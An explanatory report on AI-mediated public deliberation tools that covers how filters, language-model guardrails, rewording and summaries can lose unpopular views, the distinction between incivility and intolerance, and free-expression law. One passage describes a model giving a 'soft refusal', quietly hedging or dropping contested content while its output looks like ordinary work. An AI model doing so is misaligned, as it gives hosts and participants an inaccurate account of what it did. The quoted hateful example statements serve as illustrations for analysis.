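# Separating Controversial Views from Harmful Content in AI-Mediated Deliberation

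## What are AI-mediated deliberation tools, and where can a view be lost?

AI-mediated deliberation tools are programs that let a group of people exchange reasons and opinions on a public question while AI screens, rewords or summarises what they write. Cities, government agencies, companies and research teams run them. The host is the body that sets up an exercise and fixes its rules, and a contribution is anything a participant submits, from a one-line statement to a long critique of a draft. Most of these tools contain guardrails, which stop or alter content that someone has judged harmful, such as threats, harassment or hate. Guardrails can also stop or alter a lawful opinion that hardly anyone else in the group shares.

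### Deliberation, polls and social media

People deliberate when they give one another reasons before a decision. Juries do this, and so do citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary residents who meet over days or weeks to advise a government. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) summarises the theory behind such panels as holding that a collective decision is legitimate when free and equal citizens have had to justify their views to each other and have had the chance to change them. Members of these panels seldom make the final decision themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, notes in its *Introduction* to a volume on AI and citizen participation that final decisions stay with elected representatives.

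A poll records opinions as they stand. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that polls usually ask for only a few judgements, give results that shift with the wording of the questions, and leave respondents no room for discussion. Losing an unpopular opinion can do far more damage in a deliberation than in a poll. If a pollster loses one questionnaire in a thousand, the percentages barely change, but a single participant in a deliberation may hold the one reason that would have changed everyone else's mind.

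Social media platforms let people answer each other, but their designers built them to hold attention. Enríquez and colleagues argue that this favours provocative posts and lets a few very active accounts dominate. Deliberation tools tend to restrict how people take part, by capping the number of comments per person, removing the reply button, or asking people to look at others' views before adding their own.

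Deliberation tools use AI because of scale. A citizens' assembly typically seats 50 to 200 people, and a facilitated discussion works best with about 6 to 12, whereas the French national consultation of 2019 drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses of AI. Several of these uses affect how a contribution is worded or what happens to it: moderation (screening for spam and hate speech), facilitation (helping a group talk and find common ground), "sense-making" (analysing and clustering large amounts of text), translation, and help with drafting. Sense-making and translation are currently among the most widespread, according to the OECD's *Conclusions* to the same volume.

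### Four platforms

Polis dates from 2012 and is maintained by a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project. The host posts an open question, and participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), the software arranges the votes in a table of participants against statements. It compresses the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. A clustering algorithm then sorts participants who voted alike into opinion groups. Polis displays the statements that best distinguish the groups, and also those that win support in every group, which its makers call group-informed consensus. Around nine in ten participants vote but never write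 a statement, so hosts usually start the conversation with "seed statements" of their own. As of 2023 the platform did all this without language processing, and the paper explores what a large language model could add.

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind research system that writes a statement on behalf of a group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of communication and consensus. Each member first submits a paragraph of opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's opinion. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule, and shows members the leading candidates. Members rank these and write critiques of the winner. The system then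 drafts revised statements, and members rank again. In the original experiments, the process stopped after one round of critiques and took about fifteen minutes per question.

*DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software built by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. A host arranges modules on successive pages, so that participants can read first, then form a view, then see what others think. The modules include text boxes, rating scales, pages of background information, and a display called Face of Crowd that shows how everyone's answers are distributed. In another module, participants vote on each other's comments. There is also an "AI Socratic dialogue", in which a chatbot generates questions to make people reflect on their own opinions.

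Decidim, also open source, is a general platform for citizen participation that cities use for proposals, debates, votes and participatory budgets. The University of Barcelona (2021) describes it as a "technopolitical project" for collaboration, deliberation and direct democracy. Barcelona launched its version in 2016, and New York's Civic Engagement Commission runs another with automatic translation by Google. Decidim itself uses little AI. Its documentation describes a spam detector that applies a Bayesian classifier, a simple statistical method for sorting text, to user profiles and content.

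### One contribution, followed through

Enríquez and colleagues divide online deliberation into four stages: input, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis. Suppose a city asks what it should do with an empty school. Most participants favour using it to house refugees, but one resident disagrees and wants to write, "We keep hearing we owe newcomers a home. House the people on the waiting list first."

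At the input stage, a tool may transcribe her speech, translate it, or help her draft. A drafting assistant might offer her "I would like us to consider the needs of existing residents too", which is more polite but no longer opposes anything. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* lists a milder version of this worry, that drafting help may affect the originality of what people submit. A filter or a moderator may also screen her text before anyone else sees it.

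In the next stage, reflection, deliberation.io's Socratic module might ask her why the waiting list should come first and whether it ever should not. Face of Crowd might show her that her view is near the far end of the distribution. She may then change her mind, which is a legitimate outcome because deliberation exists partly to let people do so. Or she may keep her opinion but decide she would rather not be the one to voice it.

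If she goes ahead, other participants read her statement and respond, though not always all of them, because software often decides who sees what. Polis picks statements for each participant semi-randomly, giving extra weight to those that help locate people among the opinion groups, have high agreement, are skipped by few people, or are new. Her statement is more likely to be shown if it splits the groups and less likely if nearly everyone disagrees with it.

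At the synthesis stage, the host turns the exchange into something a council can read. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that finds agreement among positions people have written and AI that generates its own consensus statement. Polis is of the first kind. A participant's sentence may not appear in its report, but if it does, it appears in her own words with a tally beside it. The Habermas Machine writes the statement itself, so her view survives only to the extent that the drafting model includes it in a candidate statement and that candidate wins, though she can criticise the result. A reward model predicts her vote in the simulated election, and a wrong prediction counts as a vote she would not have cast.

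Real platforms merge or reorder the four stages, as Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge. The Habermas Machine, for example, in effect shows the group a synthesis first, and participants then exchange views by critiquing it.

### Where the guardrails sit

Some guardrails are built into the language model. Its developer chose the training data and adjusted the model's behaviour in further training, and these choices affect which subjects it declines and which it handles cautiously. A host that uses a commercial model inherits these guardrails and usually cannot inspect them.

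Filters are separate programs that a platform or host runs alongside a language model or without one. A typical filter gives each text a score for toxicity or spam, and someone decides what score is too high. The *New York Times* and *Le Monde* have used a well-known filter, Perspective API from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, to flag and remove toxic reader comments. Decidim has a spam detector that its host can train on the platform's own content.

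The platform's rules include written codes of conduct and software features such as a character limit, a cap on comments, or a setting that hides every statement until someone approves it. Human moderators apply these rules and may review or overrule the filters. They also use their own judgement about what belongs in the conversation. Small and colleagues report having seen some moderators remove reasonable positions because those positions challenged how the host had framed the question.

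No single party controls the four layers. People Powered's *Best practices for platform managers using AI*, a guide for people who run participation platforms, warns that whoever sets an AI moderator's rules can dictate what is permissible to say, whether that is the AI developer, the platform developer or the host. For example, a city's code of conduct may plainly allow an argument against refugee housing, but the model the city has licensed may describe that argument only vaguely in every summary.

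Guardrails also differ in how much choice they leave the participant. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that enforces norms from AI that enables people to meet norms they already endorse. A filter that blocks the resident's statement enforces a norm, while a tool that suggests a calmer phrasing and lets her ignore it nominally enables her to meet one. How free she is to ignore the suggestion depends on what happens to her statement if she keeps her own words.

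### Five ways to lose a view

A view can drop out of a deliberation in these ways:

1. A filter or moderator rejects the contribution on entry, and other participants never see it. If the contribution was legitimate, the rejection is a false positive.
2. The language model refuses to process it, so that it goes untranslated, unclassified or unsummarised.
3. A model or a moderator rewords it, and the new version makes a weaker or different claim.
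4. The summary or group statement leaves it out. The OECD's chapter on risks describes consensus drafts that settle on "central options" and flatten the debate.
5. The person who holds it decides not to speak. She may fear the reaction of others, since peer pressure within a community punishes unorthodox views, or may find the whole process too complicated to join.

Rejection and refusal both leave a trace that software can record. A rejected statement is labeled in the database, and a refusal produces an error, an empty field or a stock apology that a program can search for. Participants may not see this trace, however. *Moderation*, the Computational Democracy Project's guide for Polis hosts, states that participants get no feedback on whether a moderator accepted their comment. The data export lists the rejected comments, and the guide advises hosts to publish it. If a host keeps the export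 private, only the host can see which comments were rejected.

A model can also give a soft refusal, in which it hedges, changes the subject or drops the contested part without saying that it is avoiding the task. The output looks like ordinary work, so a search for error messages will miss it. The effect is the same as rewording or omitting the view.

When a tool rewords a contribution, the original may stay in the database next to the new version, but no label marks a change in meaning. Somebody has to read both to find it, and the best judge is the person who wrote the original, who may never be consulted. Omission is even harder to find, because the summary doesn't show what was left out. A reader must check each contribution against the summary, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in public engagement, argues in Reboot Democracy's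 *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. She asks for traceability, a path from the synthesis back to what people said, and contestability, a way for those people to dispute the synthesis.

Silence leaves the least evidence of a lost view, because there is no text to compare. In the records, a resident who was afraid to object looks the same as one who had no opinion. If she spoke earlier and then stopped, she looks the same as one whom the others persuaded.

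A host's report of few rejections and no refusals is weak evidence that unpopular views survived, because views can also be lost during synthesis, where losses are hard to see. The growth of sense-making tools makes this worse by moving more of the work to that stage.

### Minority positions and minority groups

A minority position is an opinion that few participants hold. Which positions are in the minority depends on the question and on who takes part. For example, opposition to rent control may be rare in a consultation full of tenants but common across the city. A minority group is a set of people who share an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or similar trait and who are few or disadvantaged in the population. Members of such a group often agree with the majority, and people with very unpopular opinions often don't belong to a minority group. Hosts who promise to protect "minority voices"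 may not notice that the phrase covers both minority positions and minority groups.

The two promises can conflict when the minority position is about the minority group. A host who wants to protect the position would let nearly everything through, including the resident's statement about the waiting list and perhaps one that calls refugees vermin and demands that the town drive them out. Small and colleagues hold that violent or dignity-impairing speech limits full participation, and a refugee who reads the second statement may well close the page. The host could filter strictly to protect the group, but because the two statements share a subject and some vocabulary, a strict filter or a nervous moderator may remove both.

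The resident's rejected statement appears in the data, but the refugee's departure does not. A host that counts only rejections will therefore see the harm done by strict moderation but not by lenient moderation.

A host that tightens its rules to protect a minority group can also end up silencing some of that group's members. Small and colleagues expect that people from historically marginalised communities will more often phrase points in ways that mainstream moderators dislike, and that the moderators will then keep a more "palatable" version of the same point. The OECD's risk chapter adds that AI systems work unevenly across languages and may filter the contributions of linguistic minorities poorly.

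The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism*, a short page of advice for Polis hosts, tells moderators to leave in opinions that strike them as extreme, because the vote may show that half the population agrees. It makes an exception for abusive or hateful statements, but leaves moderators to decide which statements those are.

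## What separates a controversial view from harmful content?

A moderator can judge a contribution by its wording or by what it claims about other people, and the two approaches often lead to different conclusions. For example, one resident might swear at the council over its budget, while another politely proposes that some of his neighbours should have no say in it. Researchers who study political talk call the swearing incivility and the proposal intolerance. This distinction is the most useful one for separating unpopular opinions from speech that moderators have reason to exclude from a deliberation, though it doesn't resolve some hard cases.

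### Tone and substance

In *Beyond Incivility*, the communication researcher Patrícia Rossini (2022) argues that people worried about harm to democracy should look less at the tone of political talk and more at intolerance. Rossini defines incivility as coming from a feature of a comment, such as a swear word or an insult. Removing that feature makes the comment civil without changing its substance. For example, "Scrap the bloody school plan" and "Scrap the school plan" make the same demand.

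Intolerance lies in what a message says, so polite wording doesn't remove it. Rossini counts speech as intolerant if it demeans or silences people for traits such as ethnicity, religion or sexuality, attacks individual rights, or encourages violence. One of her examples, the claim that people on welfare should lose the vote, contains no rude words. Hate speech is a narrow subtype of intolerance, because people can call for others' exclusion without expressing hatred.

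She bases this distinction on democratic theory. People can be rude to each other and still accept each other as equals, and the target of an insult can answer back. But a demand that someone lose their vote attacks their right to take part in the argument.

Terms vary across this research. Rossini points out that Zizi Papacharissi drew a similar line in 2004, but called rudeness "impoliteness" and kept "incivility" for threats to democratic values. A host that borrows a civility policy should check what its author meant by "incivility".

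### What people write under political news

To see whether the two kinds of speech separate in practice, Rossini collected comments on 157 political stories that Portal UOL, Brazil's largest online news portal, shared on Facebook between February and July 2015. The comments came from Facebook and from the news sites that had published the stories. She sampled 12,330 of the 55,053 comments, in consecutive runs so that the coders could see what each one was answering.

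Two coders marked each comment separately for incivility (profanity, personal attacks, accusations of lying, attacks on arguments) and for intolerance. Intolerance included racism, xenophobia, homophobia, religious intolerance, offensive stereotypes, violent threats, and attacks on people for their gender or economic status. On a test batch of 636 comments, the coders' agreement was 0.83 for incivility and 0.88 for intolerance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

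Of all the comments, 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% were intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil.

Incivility and intolerance also appeared in different kinds of comments. Comments that disagreed with others had 2.3 times the odds of being uncivil. Uncivil comments had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a reason for their opinion, while intolerant comments had about 0.8 times the odds. Rossini concludes that rudeness often accompanies real argument, whereas intolerance is more common among like-minded people. Her evidence for the second claim is weaker, because her statistical model found no significant link between intolerance and disagreement.

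Two features of the sample limit how far a host can rely on these figures. Moderators on the news sites removed some comments before Rossini collected the data, and the odds of intolerance were about 1.4 times higher on Facebook, where the publisher did not moderate systematically. The 7.8% therefore covers only comments that remained after moderation, and the share among all submitted comments was probably higher. News commenters also choose to react to a headline, while participants in a consultation answer a host's question, so their comments may be milder.

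Italian comments show a similar imbalance. Researchers labelled 3,000 comments by hand, then used software to classify a sample of 125,436 from the Facebook pages of five party leaders in the eight weeks before the 2018 general election. Of these, 14.6% were impolite and 2.6% were intolerant. But the rudeness differed from that in Brazil. Four-fifths of the impolite comments attacked rival politicians or their supporters without mentioning any issue. That may be because people use a leader's campaign page to support their side and mock the other. Still, a host shouldn't assume that an impolite comment also makes an argument.

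### Taking "harmful" apart

The label "harmful" on a moderator's form covers at least five questions: what a contribution proposes, whom it is about, what tone it takes, whether it calls on anyone to act, and what it asserts as fact. The answers vary independently, and each suggests a different response. A host can suggest calmer wording for a rude contribution or publish evidence next to a doubtful factual claim, but should remove a threat and perhaps report it to the police.

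Uncivil and intolerant comments tended to have different targets in the Brazilian data. *Toxic for Whom?* (Rossini, 2019), a companion analysis of the same comments, found that 48.5% of uncivil comments on Facebook targeted politicians and political institutions, while 4.2% targeted minorities (including women and the poor). Among intolerant Facebook comments, 40.7% targeted minorities and 10.5% targeted the political sphere. Much of what a civility filter removes would therefore be angry criticism of people in power.

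The call to action should be a separate question because a threat works even on someone who doesn't believe the argument around it. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) treat violent threats as a third type of toxic speech, separate from incivility and intolerance. Rossini instead counts them as a form of intolerance. The law on incitement applies narrower tests.

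Suppose the city with the empty school now asks whether to use it to house asylum seekers, who have applied for refugee protection and are waiting for a decision. The city receives eight contributions. The last column of the table shows what happens if a moderator removes every rude contribution and keeps the rest. "Wrongly" marks a decision that the contribution's substance doesn't justify.

| Contribution | Tone | Substance | Result of a rule against rudeness |
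|---|---|---|---|
| "The conversion costs too much. I'm against it." | Civil | Tolerant | Kept |
| "Another bloody stupid waste of our money." | Uncivil | Tolerant | Removed, wrongly |
| "Anyone against this is a racist moron." | Uncivil | Tolerant: insults opponents but leaves them their rights | Removed, wrongly |
| "Crime went up in the next town after a hostel opened. Has anyone checked?" | Civil | Tolerant: makes a factual claim | Kept |
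| "Asylum seekers should wait a year before they can apply for a city flat." | Civil | Disputed: limits an entitlement | Kept |
| "With respect, the Muslims among them should have no right to speak at public meetings." | Civil | Intolerant | Kept, wrongly |
| "They're parasites. Drive the lot of them out of town." | Uncivil | Intolerant | Removed |
| "I'd advise the families not to move in. Old schools burn easily." | Civil | Intolerant: a threat | Kept, wrongly |

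The rule silences a taxpayer and a shelter supporter but allows a threat of arson and a call to strip Muslims of a political right. A host might still ask the supporter to stop calling people morons, since insults can drive others away, but her wording is no reason to discard her view that the opposition is prejudiced.

Rossini's counts give an idea of how common such errors are, which eight invented sentences cannot show. A moderator who removed every uncivil comment in her sample would have deleted about 4,660 comments. Roughly 4,160 of these contained no intolerance, about eight for each intolerant comment deleted. The moderator would also have left up nearly half of the intolerant comments, about 460 of roughly 960.

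The rule works better on some material. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) applied the same two labels to 2,030 memes from an existing hate-detection test collection. Of these, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, and 6% were only intolerant, so removing the uncivil memes would have caught more than four-fifths of the intolerant ones. The two labels overlap more in a collection assembled to contain hate than in ordinary political talk. A public consultation is presumably closer to the news comments.

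Existing software tends to flag rudeness more than intolerance. Bruns (2024), in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, reports a talk in which Rossini compared automatic toxicity scores with human labels on tweets about immigration. Profanity and insults got the highest scores, while discrimination and hostility scored lower. But filters can be designed to separate rudeness from intolerance. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, had students label 40,136 British and American tweets on immigration for four kinds of rude tone and two kinds of intolerance. They then trained models that predicted the separate labels with good accuracy. In the meme study, GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model not trained specifically for the task, matched the human label for intolerance 81% of the time and for incivility 74% of the time.

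### Hard cases

People who apply the distinction carefully agree on most comments, but doing so takes practice. Herrmann and colleagues had two experts and one trained non-expert label every meme. The experts agreed on whether a meme was intolerant 90% of the time. The non-expert matched each of them on fewer than 70% of memes, only moderately better than chance. Bianchi and colleagues had their students meet and settle every disagreement under expert supervision. A volunteer moderator with an hour's briefing will perform more like the non-expert than the experts, and will struggle most with borderline cases.

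Some lawful proposals would reduce a group's rights. In 2015, Brazil's congress was debating a bill to lower the age of criminal responsibility from 18 to 16. Rossini mentions that many of the news stories she studied referred to the bill, and that teenagers involved in crime were among the targets of intolerant comments. Writing that such teenagers deserve to die was plainly intolerant. People who backed the bill also wanted to take a legal protection away from a group, but elected legislators were debating the same position.

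A literal reading of "attacks individual rights" covers both comments. The three annotators in the meme study had a label for claims that certain groups lack equal civil, political or human rights. They used it 56 times in total, but a majority agreed on it for only six memes. By contrast, they used the racism label 815 times, and a majority agreed on it for 208 memes.

A moderator can better distinguish a controversial proposal from a harmful one by asking two questions. The first is whether the people affected could still take part in the debate. Asylum seekers who must wait a year for a flat can still object to the wait and try to have it reversed, but Muslims barred from speaking at public meetings have lost the means to object. The second is whether the proposal is justified by a circumstance that could apply to anyone, such as age or length of residence, or by the idea that members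 of a group are worth less.

These questions don't settle every case. Rossini's example about welfare and voting fails the first, but so does every minimum voting age. A host that asks whether 16-year-olds should vote has opened a group's political rights to debate, and cannot then treat "no" as intolerance. Asking whether prisoners or non-citizens should vote raises the same difficulty. Where a legislature could lawfully adopt the measure, it is usually better to keep the contribution, because a report that omits an available option misinforms the officials who will read it. The host can keep it without endorsing it or shielding it from criticism.

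**Quoted slurs.** An asylum seeker writes that a man on the bus called her a slur, and she spells out the word. A keyword filter could flag her contribution, even though she is reporting intolerance rather than expressing it. Rossini's coders looked for harmful or discriminatory intent, which her statement lacks. Removing it would silence the target of the abuse for describing it. But people can also use quotation to disguise their own intolerance, as when someone writes that he is "only repeating what everyone calls them". The moderator has to judge whether the writer endorses the slur.

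This sort of judgement is also hard for software. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on hand-written sentences, including harmless ones such as "There is no hatred in my heart for you immigrants." Their best model was right on 71% of the sentences about immigration. Current language models are far more capable than that 2022 system, but a host may well use an older and cheaper filter.

**Religious doctrine.** Suppose the consultation also asks whether same-sex couples should get family rooms in the shelter. A participant answers that his faith teaches that marriage is between a man and a woman. On its own, this is a statement of belief, and many deliberations need to include it because it explains how part of the public reasons. If he adds that same-sex couples should therefore get no family rooms, he is proposing unequal treatment, and the questions about lawful proposals apply.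 If he says that gay people are unfit to live near children, he is demeaning a group, even if he bases the claim on doctrine.

A claim's religious origin should count neither for nor against it. An atheist who made the same demand about family rooms would deserve the same treatment. The coders' lists include both religious intolerance and homophobia, so a moderator who dismissed the man's answer merely because he is devout would be committing the first to prevent the second.

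Some controversial views are factual claims that moderators once treated as misinformation. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in late May, the same week that President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to examine whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory accident. The origin of the virus was still in dispute, but the range of claims that officials and scientists would discuss in public had changed. For about three months, Facebook had enforced a consensus that was weaker than it appeared.

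A moderator cannot judge whether a claim is true from its tone or substance, in Rossini's sense, because a false claim can be courteous and respectful of everyone's rights. In a deliberation, the usual remedy for a false claim is to answer it. If a resident says that crime rose in the next town after a hostel opened, the host can post the police figures next to her comment, and if she is wrong, the host has at least learned what people believe. Two exceptions seem justified. A false notice that the public meeting has moved to another day keeps people from taking part, so the host should take it down. A claim that all asylum seekers are criminals is a stereotype about a group as well as a factual claim, so the test for intolerance applies to it regardless of the crime figures.

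### Is "intolerance" a neutral standard?

A sceptic will say that the word "intolerance" contains a hidden political position, because someone has to decide which groups the rule protects and which rights count as basic, and the academics who draw up such lists may share political views. On the Italian leaders' pages, coders classed 5.3% of comments under posts by the radical-right leader Matteo Salvini as intolerant, compared with 0.6% under posts by the centre-left leader Matteo Renzi. Salvini's followers may have been more intolerant, but the coding defined intolerance largely through attacks on people for traits such as race, religion or immigrant status, and immigration was Salvini's main theme. Coders using that definition will find most of their cases in arguments about those traits.

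The meme study gives this objection some support. Herrmann and colleagues also coded the memes for political intolerance, which they define as delegitimising opposing political views or calling for the elimination of political actors. The creators of the original collection had marked 92% of the racist memes as hateful, but only 35% of the politically intolerant ones. A tool trained on those labels would protect ethnic groups much better than it protects people with hated opinions. Herrmann and colleagues accept that a platform may have good reasons for such a priority, but want it to be a conscious governance decision, not an accident of the training data.

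It is not clear that intolerance is easier to identify than rudeness. Rossini describes intolerance as "less susceptible to interpretation", and her coders agreed on it slightly more often than on rudeness. In the meme study, however, the non-expert's agreement with the experts was about equally poor for both.

The best reply is to define intolerance by what a speaker would do to people, whoever those people are. It is then intolerant to deny people a voice in public decisions, threaten them or demand their expulsion, whether they are refugees, evangelical Christians or members of the governing party. Viewpoint neutrality means that a rule applies in the same way whichever side a speaker takes. A host can check for it with a paired test, submitting two contributions that differ only in the side taken and comparing the results. If "Muslims should have no right to speak at public meetings"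 is intolerant, so is "People who voted against the shelter should have no right to speak at public meetings," and a moderator who removes only one of them is biased. Unequal removal rates across a consultation are much weaker evidence of bias, because one side may have written more threats.

Even a rule that passes the test favours equal standing over its denial, and some people reject equal standing. A social network might try to stay neutral on this, but a host that invites every resident to help decide what to do with a school has already assumed that every resident counts. That assumption leaves open who should get the flats and how long anyone should wait for one. The sceptic's worry remains strongest when a proposal about the flats may also deny some residents equal standing. For such cases, a host does best to publish its definition, with worked examples, before the first contribution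 arrives.

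## What do free-expression standards require of the host?

Whether a host may enforce its definition of intolerance depends on who the host is and where it operates. If a French city, an American federal agency and a private company each deleted the same sentence for the same reason, only one of them might be breaking the law. More than 170 states share a starting point in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty.

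### The three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant bars governments from interfering with what people think and lets them restrict what people express only under the conditions in Article 19(3). United Nations guidance on hate speech gives these conditions as a three-part test: a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

Legality concerns how a rule is written. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that people must be able to look up a restriction and adjust their conduct to it, and that officials must not have unlimited discretion in enforcing it. A code of conduct that bans "harmful content" without further detail does poorly on both requirements, as does a toxicity filter with a cut-off that only the vendor knows.

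The Covenant recognizes only these legitimate aims for restricting expression: protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A city that removes threats against refugees is protecting the rights of others. Sparing the mayor embarrassment and keeping the conversation positive are not legitimate aims under the Covenant.

Necessity is usually the hardest part to satisfy. The host must be able to connect the contribution to a specific harm and pick the least intrusive measure that would prevent that harm. Suppose a keyword filter blocks the asylum seeker's statement because she spelled out the slur a man had called her on the bus. The city's aim is legitimate, but it could have held her statement until a moderator read it, so the block was unnecessary. Proportionality then requires the host to weigh what the restriction achieves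 against what the speaker loses. A participant whose statement is rejected loses less than someone fined by a court, because she can still publish her view elsewhere. But she can't show it to the other participants, which was her reason for writing it.

### Incitement and the Rabat factors

Article 20(2) of the Covenant also obliges states to outlaw advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites others to discrimination, hostility or violence. A hateful opinion alone doesn't qualify, because the speaker must be urging an audience towards one of these. The listed grounds don't include sexuality or disability, so a state that wants to ban incitement against gay or disabled people must justify the ban under Article 19(3). The Human Rights Committee holds that laws made under Article 20 must also pass the three-part test. The United States joined the Covenant with a reservation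 that Article 20 does not oblige it to restrict speech its constitution protects.

The *Rabat Plan of Action* (OHCHR, 2013) contains the standard method for recognising incitement, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) developed through expert workshops in 2011 and 2012. The method has six factors. According to a one-page version (OHCHR, 2022), a statement should meet all six before a state treats it as a crime.

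The rudest contribution to the imaginary consultation about housing asylum seekers in an empty school is "They're parasites. Drive the lot of them out of town." The table applies the factors to this comment in two different sets of circumstances.

| Factor | A resident submits it to the consultation | A party leader shouts it outside the school |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The city has asked for opinions, and the town is calm | A mob attacked a hostel nearby last week |
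| Speaker | Nobody knows who she is | The crowd came to hear him |
| Intent | Unclear: she may be venting, or may want the council to vote no | He tells people to bring petrol |
| Content and form | Dehumanising and blunt, with no plan of action | The same words, as an instruction |
| Extent | Some of a few hundred participants see it | A large crowd and a live stream |
| Likelihood of harm | Low | High, within the hour |

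The leader's statement very probably qualifies as criminal incitement, but the resident's falls well short. A council officer who quotes the resident in a report commits no offence either. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text on hate speech law, points out that incitement requires advocacy and that merely distributing someone else's words is not enough.

A filter that reads only the submitted text has direct evidence on just one of the six factors, content and form. The host could give a language model the question and describe the town's events that week, which would help it assess context, but intent and likelihood would remain guesses. A label such as "incitement" in a moderation log should therefore count as a reason for human review, not as a legal finding.

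The Rabat test also sets the threshold for criminal punishment, which is much higher than the threshold for moderation. The plan separates criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and from speech that justifies neither but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* on online hate speech likewise advises states to criminalise such speech only in the gravest situations. So the city doesn't have to publish the resident's statement just because it isn't a crime. The city may remove it if a clear published rule covers it and the removal protects other people's right to take part.

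### Cities, companies and research teams

The Covenant binds states, including their cities and agencies. A city keeps its duties when it hires a contractor, so it may be responsible for a guardrail that came with the model it licensed.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, state that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. This means adopting a public human rights policy, looking for harm that their products cause, and providing a remedy when they find it. For the developer of a deliberation tool, this would include checking whether its filter rejects one side's arguments more readily than the other's. The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue under them. Some companies go further by choice, such as Meta, whose Oversight Board reviews the company's moderation decisions against Article 19.

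In the United States, private hosts also have free-speech rights. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company can exclude opponents of refugee housing from a consultation, though the result would not represent public opinion. A university's obligations depend on whether it is public or private. Among the universities that built deliberation.io, Berkeley is public and must follow the First Amendment, while Stanford and MIT are private.

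### Europe: offensive ideas and the duty to give reasons

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a test much like the Covenant's. Its best-known interpretation comes from *Handyside v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1976. Police had seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a manual for schoolchildren that included a section on sex, and an English court had convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws. The European Court wrote that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population, because a democratic society needs pluralism and tolerance.

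Handyside still lost, because the judges gave national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or room for their own judgement, about what protecting children's morals required. A European city therefore can't remove a contribution just because residents find it shocking, but if it has a better reason, the court may defer to it. In *Féret v Belgium* (2009), the court even upheld a party leader's criminal conviction over leaflets against immigration, one of which called for sending non-European job-seekers home. Three of the seven judges dissented. Given that decision, the court would be unlikely to rule against a European city that deleted the "parasites" statement.

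The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, deals mostly with procedure. Hosting services, which store content for their users, must give people a way to report illegal content. When they remove or demote a user's content, they must tell the user why and whether software made the decision. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not leave complaints entirely to software.

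How much of this reaches a deliberation tool depends on how the host has set it up:

- The Act covers services that someone normally provides for payment, though the users need not be the ones paying. Non-profit status is no exemption in itself, since the European Commission has designated Wikipedia as a very large platform. A firm that hosts consultations for cities is probably covered. A city that runs its own copy of Decidim on tax money is probably not, but the point is unsettled.
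- A tool that anyone can join spreads content to the public. A citizens' assembly in which the organisers choose the members does not, so the complaint rules don't apply to its online forum.
- Platform companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from the complaint rules. Many specialist vendors are likely to be that small. They still have to give reasons.
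- The duty to give reasons applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details. An anonymous participant may never hear anything.

Polis rejects statements without notifying the participants who wrote them. A commercial host in Europe that had collected email addresses would find this hard to defend under the EU's Digital Services Act. But the Act does little for views left out during synthesis, because its duty to give reasons applies when a service restricts a specific item, and a summary that omits someone's argument leaves the original text in place.

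### The United States: forums and viewpoints

Under American law, how far the government may restrict speech depends on where people are speaking. In parks and on pavements, which are traditional public forums, the government needs an exceptionally strong reason to restrict speech by subject, and may not restrict it by viewpoint at all. The same rules apply to any space it deliberately opens for general debate. It can instead open a limited public forum, a space for certain speakers or subjects, such as the comment period at a school board meeting. There it may keep people to the subject if its rules are reasonable given the forum's purpose and neutral between viewpoints.

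A city consultation on how to use an empty school would normally be a limited public forum. The city could delete off-topic complaints about potholes, but it could not delete opposition to refugee housing while keeping support for it, because that would be viewpoint discrimination.

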